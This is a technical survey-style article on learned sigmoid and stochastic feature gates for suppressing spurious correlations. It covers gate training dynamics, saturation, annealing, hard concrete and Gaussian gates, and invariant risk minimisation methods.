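# Learned sigmoid gates for suppressing spurious features

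## What a feature gate is and what it is meant to do

A feature gate is a trainable number between 0 and 1 that multiplies one feature of a machine-learning model, either a raw input or a quantity computed from the input, before the rest of the model uses it. A gate near 1 leaves the feature almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 reduces it to almost nothing. In a learned sigmoid gate, gradient descent sets the number during training, and the sigmoid function keeps it between 0 and 1. Researchers first used such gates to make neural networks sparser and easier to interpret. A newer use is to stop a model from relying on spurious features, which help prediction in the training data but become unhelpful or misleading where the model is used.

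### A classifier that relies on the scanner

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used breast MRI scans from a collection of more than 900 patients at one university hospital, some made on 1.5-tesla machines and others on 3-tesla machines. They built a training set in which every image with a tumour came from one kind of machine and every image without a tumour came from the other. Two standard image networks trained on this set reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same pairing. On images from 150 other patients, where the pairing did not hold, they scored 52% and 55%, barely better than chance. The same two networks, trained on fewer images drawn at random, scored 77% and 79% on those patients. The failing networks labelled all 1.5-tesla images as tumours and all 3-tesla images as clear, although a person cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye.

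Field strength is the spurious feature here, and the lesion's appearance is the core feature, a feature whose relation to the label holds both in training and when the model is used.

Won and colleagues deliberately built a complete pairing, which rarely occurs in hospital data, but weaker pairings arise on their own. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image, often in a way particular to the hospital, and the networks detected it. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from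 a third. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. When the researchers resampled the data so that both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly disappeared (0.739 against 0.732), which is good evidence that the difference in rates had caused it.

The problem remains even with identical equipment. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer method that combines laser light and ultrasound. Their networks could tell two machines of the same model apart perfectly, even after the images were corrected for known hardware faults. Where machine and illness were correlated in training, the disease classifiers used the machine as a cue.

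A correlation in the training data does not always ruin a model, however. Won and colleagues repeated their experiment with ethnicity, menopausal status and type of surgery in place of field strength, and accuracy on the unbiased patients stayed at about 70% or above. The cue also has to be easy for a network to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, for a simplified model of training, that networks tend to learn strong and frequent spurious cues first.

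### Environments, groups and a formal definition

Each hospital system in the X-ray study is an environment, a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions. Comparing environments offers a way to tell core features from spurious ones without medical knowledge. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give the usual criterion: a set of features V is invariant if the probability of the label given V, P(Y | V), is the same in every environment. A lesion that means cancer in every hospital meets this criterion, but a token that goes with pneumonia only because of where the film was taken does not.

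*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. The MRI case has four groups: tumour at 1.5 tesla, tumour at 3 tesla, no tumour at 1.5 tesla and no tumour at 3 tesla. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. A classifier that predicts from field strength alone gets two groups entirely right and the other two entirely wrong, so if the groups are equal in size, its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

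Average accuracy barely reflects such failures when the affected group is rare. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, usually matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird and background on which it did worst.

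A more exact definition of the two kinds of feature comes from work on choosing optimisation algorithms. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split a model's input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and state two conditions:

- in training, z_spurious and the label y are dependent, given z_core;
- in deployment, z_spurious and y are independent, given z_core.

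During training, but not deployment, the spurious part adds information about the label that the core part lacks. For the MRI networks, someone who already knows what the lesion looks like can improve a guess by checking the field strength, but only in the biased training set.

Because the definition conditions on z_core, a spurious feature may still correlate with the label in deployment, in the same direction as in training or the opposite one, as long as it adds no information beyond the core feature. Strictly read, the definition excludes a feature that still adds information in deployment but with its sign reversed. It is sensible to count that feature as spurious too, because a model fitted to the old sign will use the feature in the wrong direction. The definition also depends on the particular pair of training and deployment settings. Field strength could be harmless in a clinic that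 resembles the training data and cause serious errors in another.

Tanaka and colleagues also measured how leaving out spurious features affects a model's predictions. Their model predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a problem, using numerical summaries of the problem. With all the summaries, it explained 85% of the variance in the outcome on ordinary test problems. The researchers then stretched the problems' numerical scale, which changes many of the summaries but doesn't affect either algorithm, and the model explained only 23%. A model restricted to summaries that stretching doesn't change explained 45% in both cases, which was 40 points less than the full model on the ordinary problems but 22 points more on the stretched ones.

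### The gate and its loss

For feature j, the gate is

g_j = σ(a_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j)).

Training adjusts the gate logit a_j, which can be any real number. A logit of 0 gives a half-open gate of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives about 0.98, and a logit of −4 gives about 0.02. The gate never reaches exactly 0 or 1. Near either end it saturates, meaning its gradient almost vanishes.

Most methods of this kind minimise some version of the following loss:

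L = task loss of f(g ⊙ x) + λ Σ c_j g_j.

Here x is the list of features, g is the list of gates, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The function f is the rest of the model, which usually trains at the same time as the gates. The task loss measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The second term, the gate penalty, penalizes open gates. The judgement signal c_j sets how strongly the penalty applies to feature j, and it may come from a statistic, a comparison of environments, a person or a language model. The constant λ sets the weight of the whole penalty relative to accuracy on the training data.

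Suppose the MRI classifier has just two features, lesion appearance and field strength, and that someone has judged the second to be spurious. Then c is 0 for the lesion and 1 for field strength. Opening the field-strength gate lowers the task loss, since field strength predicts the training labels almost perfectly, but it raises the penalty. As an invented example, suppose each gate can only be fully open or fully shut, and the task loss is 0.50 with the lesion alone, 0.05 with field strength alone and 0.04 with both. Opening the field-strength gate when the lesion gate is already open reduces the task loss by 0.46, so unless λ is larger than 0.46, the field-strength gate stays open even if the feature was correctly judged to be spurious.

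### Where a gate can be attached

The simplest place to put a gate is on an input column. In a table of patient records, one gate can multiply the age column and another the hospital name column. Zuo and Wang gate columns this way in one version of their method.

In an image, no single input identifies the scanner. Field strength alters the whole picture, so a gate on any single pixel would be useless, and the gate has to go on features the network has extracted, such as the outputs of hidden neurons. Even then, information about the scanner may be spread across several features. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from one of their hospital systems into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so a gate that shut off the metal token would have left many other clues.

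One response is to separate the features first. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each latent represents one recognisable thing. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) includes a test on a classifier that has picked up both gender and profession. The test finds the latents most closely tied to gender, sets them to zero, and checks whether the classifier gets better at profession. In pathology, *EXPOSE* (2026) fits a linear classifier to predict which domain an image belongs to, uses its weights to score each latent, and masks the domain-specific latents while training another classifier to predict relapse. Both use hard gates, which are exactly 0 or exactly 1. They choose which latents to mask by score, without training a gate logit, but a sigmoid gate would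 work equally well in the same place.

Gates can also multiply groups of weights. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, start from a large pretrained model whose weights W stay frozen, and train small additions to those weights, known as low-rank adapters. They sort the adapters into groups for different kinds of evidence, such as semantic content, visual appearance, sound and background, and give each group a gate:

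W′ = W + Σ g_k ΔW_k,

where ΔW_k is the addition belonging to group k. Their optional gate penalty is the general one with c restricted to three values: +1 to push a gate shut, 0 for no preference and −1 to reward opening it. The formula also shows a limit. Shutting the gate on visual appearance removes what the adapter added, while anything the frozen weights already did with a film poster's colours remains.

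### One gate for everyone, or a gate for each input

In the basic form, a_j is a single number, so the gate on feature j has the same value for every patient. After training, anyone can read that value and see how much the gate reduces the feature.

Other designs compute the gates from data or instructions. Zuo and Wang compute a set of gates for each environment from a summary of its unlabelled data, so all patients in one hospital share gates that may differ from those of another hospital. Chung and colleagues compute theirs from a written instruction, such as one to ignore the background. Other designs use a network to compute new gates for every input. This is more flexible, but the gates can then pass on the information they should block. If a gate on a harmless feature opens for 1.5-tesla images and closes for 3-tesla ones, the rest of the model can recover the field strength from whether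 the gate is open.

### Two early designs

*Occam's Gates* (Raiman and Sidor, 2015) was an early use of gates computed for each input. It put a sigmoid gate in front of each word read by a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. It added λ Σ g_i to the loss, which is the general penalty with every c equal to 1. The aim was sparsity, not the removal of spurious features, because Raiman and Sidor reasoned that a network forced to use few words would generalise better. They raised λ gradually, since a large penalty at the start can shut all the gates. In one set of experiments, on answering questions about short stories, they also trained sentence gates to match labels marking which sentences were relevant. These labels were effectively a judgement signal, and their results were uneven. On the simplest task, accuracy was 81% with no penalty, 45% with the uniform penalty on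 words and 100% with the relevance labels. On a task about relations among three things, the order reversed, with accuracies of 51%, 66% and 40% respectively.

In *ExGate*, Son and Mishra (2018) used the plainer gate, which multiplies each hidden neuron's output by the sigmoid of a trainable bias that does not depend on the input. They trained a small network on ten kinds of picture, froze it, and then trained one set of gates on vehicles and another on animals. They used no penalty, so the task loss alone determined which gates closed. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.0%, but part of that gain must come from the test procedure, which used the true label to choose between the vehicle and animal gates.

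### Why ordinary feature selection is not enough

Statisticians have long used gates and similar devices to discard features that do not help. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, is a current example. It gives each input column a gate, with random noise added during training, and shares the gates across patients to learn which columns matter in the population as a whole. The gates have to separate the relevant columns from many noisy ones.

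Suppressing spurious features is a different task, since the features to be dropped look useful. Suppose the judgement signal in the invented MRI example is replaced with a uniform penalty, so that each open gate adds λ to the loss. The loss is then 0.05 + λ with field strength alone and 0.50 + λ with the lesion alone, a difference of 0.45 in favour of field strength for any λ. A uniform penalty can shut the lesion gate, or both gates, but it will never keep the lesion and drop field strength. Validation on more data of the same kind would not expose the mistake either, since Won and colleagues saw 99% accuracy on such data. The gate needs information from outside the pooled training loss, which the gated loss supplies through c_j.

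Researchers disagree about where that information should come from. Some think it can be obtained from the data, through statistics or comparisons between environments. Others think people or language models must identify the spurious features, because this can't be done from the data. Zuo and Wang defend a third view, that no judgement about a feature should be permanent. A spurious feature can stand in for an unmeasured cause, so its gate should open where the feature helps and close where it does harm. Three disputed points affect the choice between these views: whether a nearly closed gate removes a feature's influence, how errors in judging features affect the model, and what happens when useful and spurious features are correlated.

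## How a sigmoid gate is trained and why it closes

Gradient descent trains the gates together with the rest of the model, repeatedly moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. We can see why a gate closes by following one gate logit a_j while holding everything else fixed.

### The gradient on one gate

Only two parts of the loss depend on a_j: the task loss, and feature j's share of the gate penalty, λc_j g_j. Let m_j be the amount by which the task loss falls per unit of extra opening, so that m_j = −∂(task loss)/∂g_j. Opening the gate slightly then changes the whole loss at the rate λc_j − m_j. But training adjusts the logit, not the gate itself, and a small change in the logit moves the gate by the slope of the sigmoid, σ(a_j)(1 − σ(a_j)). The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

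∂L/∂a_j = (λc_j − m_j) · σ(a_j)(1 − σ(a_j)).

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η times this quantity from a_j at every update.

The sigmoid's slope is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether the gate opens or closes. The term λc_j is the penalty for opening the gate, and m_j is the resulting reduction in task loss. The gate closes only while the penalty is larger than the reduction, so judging a feature spurious sets only the penalty and does not guarantee that the gate will close.

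As a gate opens, the task loss often falls by less and less, which can leave the gate stuck partway. In the invented MRI example, where gates had to be fully open or fully shut, any λ above 0.46 shut the field-strength gate. Suppose instead that this gate can take any value g between 0 and 1, and that the task loss is 0.04 + 0.46(1 − g)², which gives the same losses as before at g = 0 and g = 1. The task loss then falls at a rate of m = 0.92(1 − g) as the gate opens. With λ = 0.5, the gate settles at g ≈ 0.46, where m equals λ. Shutting it takes a λ of at least 0.92, twice the earlier threshold.

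Zhuo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *BFHD*, used the same balance with the signs reversed. To find which measurements in one clinical assessment can be recovered from another, they put a gate on each predicted measurement. Their loss rewards an open gate by λ and penalizes it for any reconstruction error above a tolerance, so a gate closes only when the excess error is larger than λ.

The reduction in loss from opening a gate, m_j, also depends on how far the rest of the model has trained. In a linear model, m_j is proportional to the weight that follows the gate. That weight starts near zero, so at first even an excellent feature seems not to reduce the loss, and any positive penalty starts to close its gate. This is one reason to introduce the penalty late. In *Adaptive Band Selection for Hyperspectral Classification with Spatially Disjoint Evaluation*, El-Hajri, Karrakchou and Mousist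 (2026) trained gates on the wavelength bands of aerial images and applied no penalty for the first five passes through the data, so that the classifier became informative before the gates were penalized.

### What the sigmoid brings and what it costs

A bare trainable multiplier could in principle suppress a feature too, but nothing would keep it between 0 and 1. It could grow past 1 and amplify the feature, or turn negative and reverse the feature's sign. The penalty λc_j g_j would encourage negative values, since it would keep decreasing as g_j became more negative. The sigmoid prevents these problems by keeping the gate between 0 and 1. It is also smooth, so the gate has a usable gradient at every setting, whereas the derivative of an on/off switch is zero almost everywhere.

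The drawback of a sigmoid gate is saturation. Its slope at logit a, σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), is 0.25 at a = 0, about 0.045 at a = −3 and about 0.0025 at a = −6. The same loss gradient with respect to the gate's output therefore moves the logit about a hundred times less at −6 than at 0.

Suppose a gate starts half open, with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of opening and a reduction in task loss that stays at 0.1 per unit. The learning rate is 5, which is unrealistically large but makes the movement visible within a few updates. The first update lowers the gate's logit by 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.25 = 0.5, where 0.25 is the sigmoid's slope at the half-open point. Later updates shrink as the slope falls.

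| Updates | Logit | Gate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.235 |
| 2 | −0.97 | 0.27 | 0.199 |
| 3 | −1.37 | 0.20 | 0.162 |
| 4 | −1.69 | 0.16 | 0.131 |
| 5 | −1.95 | 0.12 | 0.109 |
| 100 | −5.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | −7.6 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The gate loses three quarters of its value in five updates. After that it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of updates, and it never reaches zero. Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022), in *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a bound of the same form for gates that have to approach 1. They point out that the sigmoid's slope affects both how far an update moves the logit and how far the logit moves the gate. The gate's speed therefore depends on the slope squared, which is about 10,000 times smaller at a logit of −6 than at 0.

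Reopening is just as slow. Suppose the rest of the model changes so that opening the gate now reduces the loss by 0.9, before the same penalty of 0.5. A gate with a logit of −3 is half open again after 14 updates. It takes about 210 updates from −6 and about 11,000 from −10. A gate that closed by mistake early in training may not reopen before training ends.

Ohno and colleagues concluded that a gate learns extreme values faster if its function saturates faster than the sigmoid, because that function has a steeper slope than the sigmoid at any given gate value close to the limit. When they replaced the sigmoid in recurrent networks with such a function, training converged sooner on tasks with very long time spans.

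### How Adam changes the speed

Most neural networks do not train by plain gradient descent. A common choice is Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the parameter by

step = α · average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε),

with default values of 0.001 for α and 10⁻⁸ for ε. If every gradient is multiplied by the same constant, the constant cancels. As long as the gradient keeps its sign and changes slowly, each step is therefore close to α however small the gradient is.

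Adam mostly cancels the effect of the sigmoid's slope on the size of a gate's updates. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the values in the table, plain gradient descent needs about a million updates to take the logit from 0 to −6. Adam needs about 6,000, and about as many to bring it back to 0. The ε in Adam's denominator starts to matter only at a logit of about −17, where the gradient is as small as ε.

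Adam also cancels most of the effect of the penalty's size. Doubling λ hardly speeds up a gate that is already closing, because λ now mainly affects whether the gate opens or closes. Noise still slows the gate. Each update uses a small batch of examples to estimate how much the feature reduces the loss. If these estimates vary by ten times the average difference between the penalty and the reduction in loss, the average step falls to about a tenth of α. Kingma and Ba regard this as desirable, since a noisy gradient is a less reliable indication of the right direction. As a result, if a feature reduces the loss by about as much as the penalty, its gate moves slowly and may still be half open when training ends.

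### Sharpening the sigmoid during training

Adam speeds up the logit but still leaves the gate short of zero. One remedy is to make the sigmoid steeper as training goes on. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, did this to prune networks, with gates on individual weights rather than on features. Their gate is

g = σ(βa),

where β rises from 1 to a final value β_T according to β = β_T^(t/T), with t the current update and T the last. At β = 1 this is the ordinary sigmoid. As β grows, the curve approaches a step that is 0 for negative logits and 1 for positive ones. Many papers describe the same device in terms of a temperature, which is 1/β, and call the gradual change annealing.

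If a logit stays at −0.1 while β rises to 200, the gate falls from 0.475 at the start to 0.20 halfway through training, 0.005 at three quarters and about two billionths at the end. Its slope with respect to the logit, now βg(1 − g), rises from 0.25 to about 2.2 at the halfway point, so sharpening makes the gate easier to move for a while. The slope then falls to 0.26 at three quarters and almost zero at the end.

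Savarese and colleagues warn against a very large β_T because the larger it is, the earlier the gradients vanish and the gates stop training. With a β_T of 10,000, the slope in the same example would already fall to 0.0045 by the halfway point. They recommend a final value of about 150 or 200. When they train in several rounds, they reset β to 1 at the start of each round so that more weights can be removed.

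In their tests, moving the initial logit between −0.3 and 0.3 had a strong and consistent effect on how many weights survived, while changing λ between 0 and 10⁻⁸ had little effect. These penalties are too small to show what a large λ would do, but the result points to a risk in using a gate to enforce a judgement, since the starting value can determine the outcome when the penalty is small.

Starting with a steep curve makes this worse. *SCAN* (2026), a method for choosing which features and interactions a model uses, therefore starts at a high temperature. At a low temperature, the random initial values would largely determine the selection, and training could hardly correct it. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports problems at both extremes for sigmoid gates inside decision trees. A fixed temperature of 100 made the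 gates almost linear, with gradients near zero, and a very low fixed temperature made learning numerically unstable. At a fixed temperature of 1, the trees reached 90.35% accuracy but lost about 7 points when the researchers converted the soft gates to hard ones.

A related remedy uses one sigmoid curve for predictions and another for gradients. In *MSRS*, Fernandez-Lopez, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained speech-recognition networks with a β of 100,000 for predictions, which makes the gates practically 0 or 1, and a β of 1 for the gates' gradients, which keeps the slope usable. They also penalized the logit itself, using λa instead of λg. The penalty's gradient with respect to the logit is then λ however saturated the gate is, and the gate closes when λ > m · slope. A wide-open gate has a small slope, so even a modest penalty can start to close it, and the logit of a closed gate keeps falling.

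### Gates that reach exactly zero

An older line of work adds noise and clips the result. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, wanted to penalise the number of non-zero weights in a network, a count known as the L0 norm. A count has no useful gradient, so they made each gate random and penalised its probability of being non-zero, which does have one. They called the result the hard concrete gate. At each update it works in three steps, shown here with the constants common in current papers:

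1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / t), with the temperature t = 2/3.
2. Stretch s from the range (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
3. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

The probability that the gate is not zero is σ(a − t log(0.1/1.1)), or about σ(a + 1.6), and this probability replaces g in the penalty. It is 0.83 at a logit of 0 and 0.01 at a logit of −6. After training, the noise is removed and the gate becomes 1.2σ(a) − 0.1, clipped in the same way. The gate is then exactly 0 for any logit below about −2.4, where the plain sigmoid would still let through 8% of the feature.

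The noise also allows a shut gate to reopen if its feature would help. With clipping alone, a shut gate would receive no task gradient, but fresh noise at every update sometimes opens it partly, and it then receives one.

Because of the randomness, however, the gate behaves differently in training and in use. At a logit of −2.4 the final gate is 0, but during training it was above 0 in about 31% of updates, so the rest of the model has learned to work with a feature that now disappears. *CLOSURE* (2026), which gates the links between channels in a time-series anomaly detector, notes that the final gate need not equal the average training gate. Savarese and colleagues pruned image networks with hard concrete gates and removed the noise as Louizos and colleagues had suggested. Accuracy fell close to random guessing once more than 90% of the weights were gone. Drawing several random sets of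 gates and keeping the best one helped a great deal, but the method still did worse than the alternatives.

Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, found a different fault. The noise in a hard concrete gate follows a logistic distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does. In pruning this hardly matters, because any set of weights will do if enough of them go. In feature selection the identity of the survivors is the result. They therefore dropped the sigmoid and used a clipped Gaussian gate,

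g = clip(μ + noise, 0, 1),

where the trainable number μ starts at 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is again the probability that the gate is above zero, here Φ(μ/0.5), with Φ the cumulative Gaussian distribution. After training the noise goes, and the gate is exactly 0 whenever μ is 0 or less.

Yamada and colleagues compared the two gates by training networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, from 20 random starting points. The Gaussian gates selected much the same pixels each time, while the hard concrete gates selected different ones. The number of pixels selected also varied less with the Gaussian gates (a variance of 1, against 3.8), although average accuracy was similar (92.4% and 91.7%). On breast cancer survival data with 221 features, the Gaussian gates kept 2 features and the hard concrete gates about 14, and the model with 2 ranked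 patients slightly better. Yamada and colleagues invented the Gaussian gates, so these comparisons may favor them, but a method meant to suppress particular features does need to select the same ones each time.

They also showed that a closed gate can reopen, which they call a "second chance". In one run, the gate on a useful feature closed early and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data, but in a version without noise it never reopened. At μ = −0.5 the final gate would be closed, but noise still moves it into the range between 0 and 1 in about 16% of updates, which lets the task gradient through.

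As with the sigmoid gate, the noisy gate removes an irrelevant feature only if λ times the slope of the penalty exceeds the slope of the task loss. Otherwise, μ moves the wrong way. The noise's standard deviation is set to 0.5 because this nearly maximizes the penalty's slope at the starting value of μ.

### A cut-off after training

The simplest remedy is to train with soft gates and then set every gate below some threshold to 0 and the rest to 1. *DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) describes this for gates computed from each input, with a sigmoid in training and a threshold in deployment. Yamada and colleagues suggest stopping early and using a threshold of 0.5 when the signal is so weak that fully training the gates would overfit the model.

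The threshold is arbitrary. In the table's example, a threshold of 0.15 would keep the feature if training stopped after four updates but remove it after five. El-Hajri and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by adding up the probabilities that their gates are open, rounding the total to a whole number, and keeping that many of the highest gates. They then train a fresh classifier on the chosen bands alone. Retraining is good practice after applying any threshold, because the old model learned its weights while it still received part of the removed feature, and those weights may have grown to compensate for a small gate.

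Some methods for finding spurious features act during training, either by adding an entropy term that penalizes half-open gates or by locking a gate once its value falls below a threshold.

### Which gates researchers use in 2026

Hard concrete gates remain common, often with their original constants. *DPMA* (2026) uses them to compress large language models made of many specialised subnetworks, *CLOSURE* uses them on links between channels, and Zhuo and colleagues apply them to clinical measurements. These gates suit tasks that need exact zeros during training and an explicit count of open gates.

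El-Hajri and colleagues combine them with two of the other remedies. They lower the temperature from 1 to 0.1 during training, and they set each starting logit according to how well the gate's band ranks at separating the classes. The logits correspond to plain sigmoid values between 0.02 and 0.90, so no gate starts saturated. With about 20 of 103 bands, their classifier reached 69.35% accuracy on one scene, against 67.11% with all the bands. Removing the ranking stage lowered accuracy by 8.84 points on that scene and 22.15 on a second. Because that stage also picks the candidate bands, these drops can't be attributed to the starting logits alone, but the design shows that a judgement about features can be built into a gate's starting value as well as its penalty.

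*GRAFT*, the survival model, uses the clipped Gaussian gate with Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 0.01. Stable selection matters here because all patients share the gates. Removing the noise after training makes the model's predictions reproducible. The clipped Gaussian gate can also close faster under Adam. At steps of 0.001, μ can fall from 0.5 to 0 in about 500 updates, while a hard concrete gate that starts at a logit of 0 needs about 2,400 to reach exactly zero, and a plain sigmoid never reaches zero.

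The gates clearly helped when the researchers added ten columns of random noise for every real column in data from 2,232 breast cancer patients. They measured the model's C-index, the chance that it correctly ranks which of two patients has the event first. The noise lowered the C-index only from 0.673 to 0.669 with gates, but from 0.676 to 0.618 without them. This ablation doesn't compare different kinds of gate, so the evidence for the Gaussian version still comes mainly from the experiments of Yamada and colleagues. It is also an easy test of the penalty, because a column of random noise barely reduces the task loss and a λ of 0.01 is enough to close its gate. At the same λ, the field-strength gate in the MRI example would stay about 99% open.

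## The view that the data can show which gates to close

In the MRI example, a uniform penalty cannot single out field strength, but data from a second hospital could if scanner and diagnosis were paired differently there. Some researchers generalize this, arguing that if a feature's relation to the label changes between environments, a model cannot rely on that feature in a new one, so the amount of change can indicate which gates to close.

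The main argument for this rule is that nobody has to know the spurious features in advance. Anyone listing suspicious features by hand would probably have missed the field strength in the MRI scans and the individual machines in the photoacoustic study, but records of the hospital or the date often come with the data. A core feature keeps its relation to the label, so a change in that relation is evidence that a feature is spurious. However, a feature whose relation to the label has not changed so far may still be spurious.

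### Penalising unstable relations

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the best-known penalty of this kind. It splits a model into a feature extractor Φ, which may contain gates, and a classifier w that works on the extracted features. The same classifier must be the best possible one in every training environment:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) separately in each environment e.

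R_e is the average loss in environment e. This constraint is too expensive to enforce exactly, since each candidate Φ would need its own search for the best classifier in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a dummy number w that always equals 1, and penalises the slope of the loss with respect to w:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (∂R_e(w · Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

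If scaling the predictions up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to the scale is not zero, so the penalty is positive.

The standard test is coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes. The digit's shape gives the right label for 75% of images in every environment. Its colour gives the right label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A classifier fitted to both training environments together using only colour is 85% confident in each prediction. This confidence is too low for the first environment and too high for the second, so the slopes are about −0.087 and +0.087. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both, and its slopes are zero.

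But the penalty on the colour classifier is small. Each squared slope is about 0.0075, while using colour instead of shape lowers the log loss from 0.56 to 0.42, so the shape classifier has the lower total only when λ is above about 19. With gates inside Φ, whether the colour gate closes depends on the same balance, except that the slope of this penalty replaces the fixed λc_j.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) ran the test themselves in *ZIN* and obtained 14.5% test accuracy with standard training and 66.4% with invariant risk minimisation. A network trained on shape alone reached 72.1%.

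### Combining the penalty with a learned mask

The penalty can fail when a large network fits the training data too closely. Zhou, Lin and colleagues proved in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) that a linear model with more features than training examples can reach zero loss in every environment by using all its features, including the spurious ones. The slopes are then also zero, so the penalty has no effect. In their tests on coloured MNIST, accuracy with IRMv1 fell from 68.5% to 60.2% as the hidden layers grew from 160 to 640 neurons.

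Their remedy, Sparse IRM, adds a mask that is learned during training. Each weight in the extractor has a mask entry that equals 1 with probability s_i and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts these probabilities together with the weights, using the IRMv1 loss, while keeping Σ s_i at most K. The algorithm doesn't use a sigmoid and instead moves the probabilities back within their limits after each update. In the linear case, Zhou and colleagues proved that if K equals the number of core features, the correct mask very probably has the lowest loss. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

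They also tested the mask and the penalty separately. The spurious feature is the background in the second data set below and a digit placed beside a photograph in the third. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, 640 neurons | Coloured objects | Photographs with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.6 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Mask only | 23.5 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
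| IRMv1 penalty only | 60.2 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| Mask and penalty | 73.6 | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| Training without the spurious feature | 74.5 | 87.9 | 83.7 |

The mask adds less than three points on any of the data sets when used alone, but about 12 to 15 points when the penalty is also used to mark unstable features. On the photographs, the combination still falls short by about 20 points.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to read the digit's colour from the first network's internal features. It succeeded 89% of the time with plain IRMv1 and 50% of the time, which is chance, with Sparse IRM. With a rival method that trains the full network before pruning it, the second network still succeeded 83% of the time. That method scored 58.4% on coloured objects, worse than no pruning. Their explanation is that the network already relies on spurious features when pruning starts, and the pruning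 discards the core ones. This is a reason to train gates alongside the model rather than after it.

### What the environments have to reveal

Some methods try to work without environment labels by guessing the environments from the data. Lin and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. In their example, feature 1 agrees with the label in 75% of the pooled data and feature 2 in 85%. Feature 1 could be core, with feature 2 agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or feature 2 could be core, with feature 1 agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both cases produce the same pooled data, so no algorithm that sees only those data can choose correctly in both.

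They confirmed this with a reversed version of coloured MNIST in which colour is the core feature. A method that infers environments from the mistakes of a biased model scored 67.2% on the original version and 17.8% on the reversed one. Invariant risk minimisation with the true environments scored 66.4% on the original and 84.7% on the reversed version.

Their own method, ZIN, needs only some side information Z about each example, such as its date or location. It learns a function ρ(Z) that divides the examples into K environments, and searches for the division that makes the following penalty as large as possible:

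Σ_k [loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of the best classifier for environment k].

Meanwhile the model trains to keep the total loss small. In the theoretical part of the paper, the feature extractor is a mask of zeros and ones over the input features. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for recovering the right mask. They write H(Y | X) for the lowest possible average log loss when predicting the label Y from X.

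1. For every division ρ, H(Y | core features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core features).
2. For every spurious feature there is a division ρ for which H(Y | feature) − H(Y | feature, ρ(Z)) is at least some positive constant C.

The first condition is that knowing the environment doesn't help predict the label once the core features are known. The second is that each spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments in at least one possible division of the data. The mask drops a core feature if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proof also assumes that every feature carries some information the others lack, and that λ lies in a suitable range. In coloured MNIST the second condition holds narrowly, since knowing the environment lowers the best loss achievable with colour only from 0.423 to 0.413.

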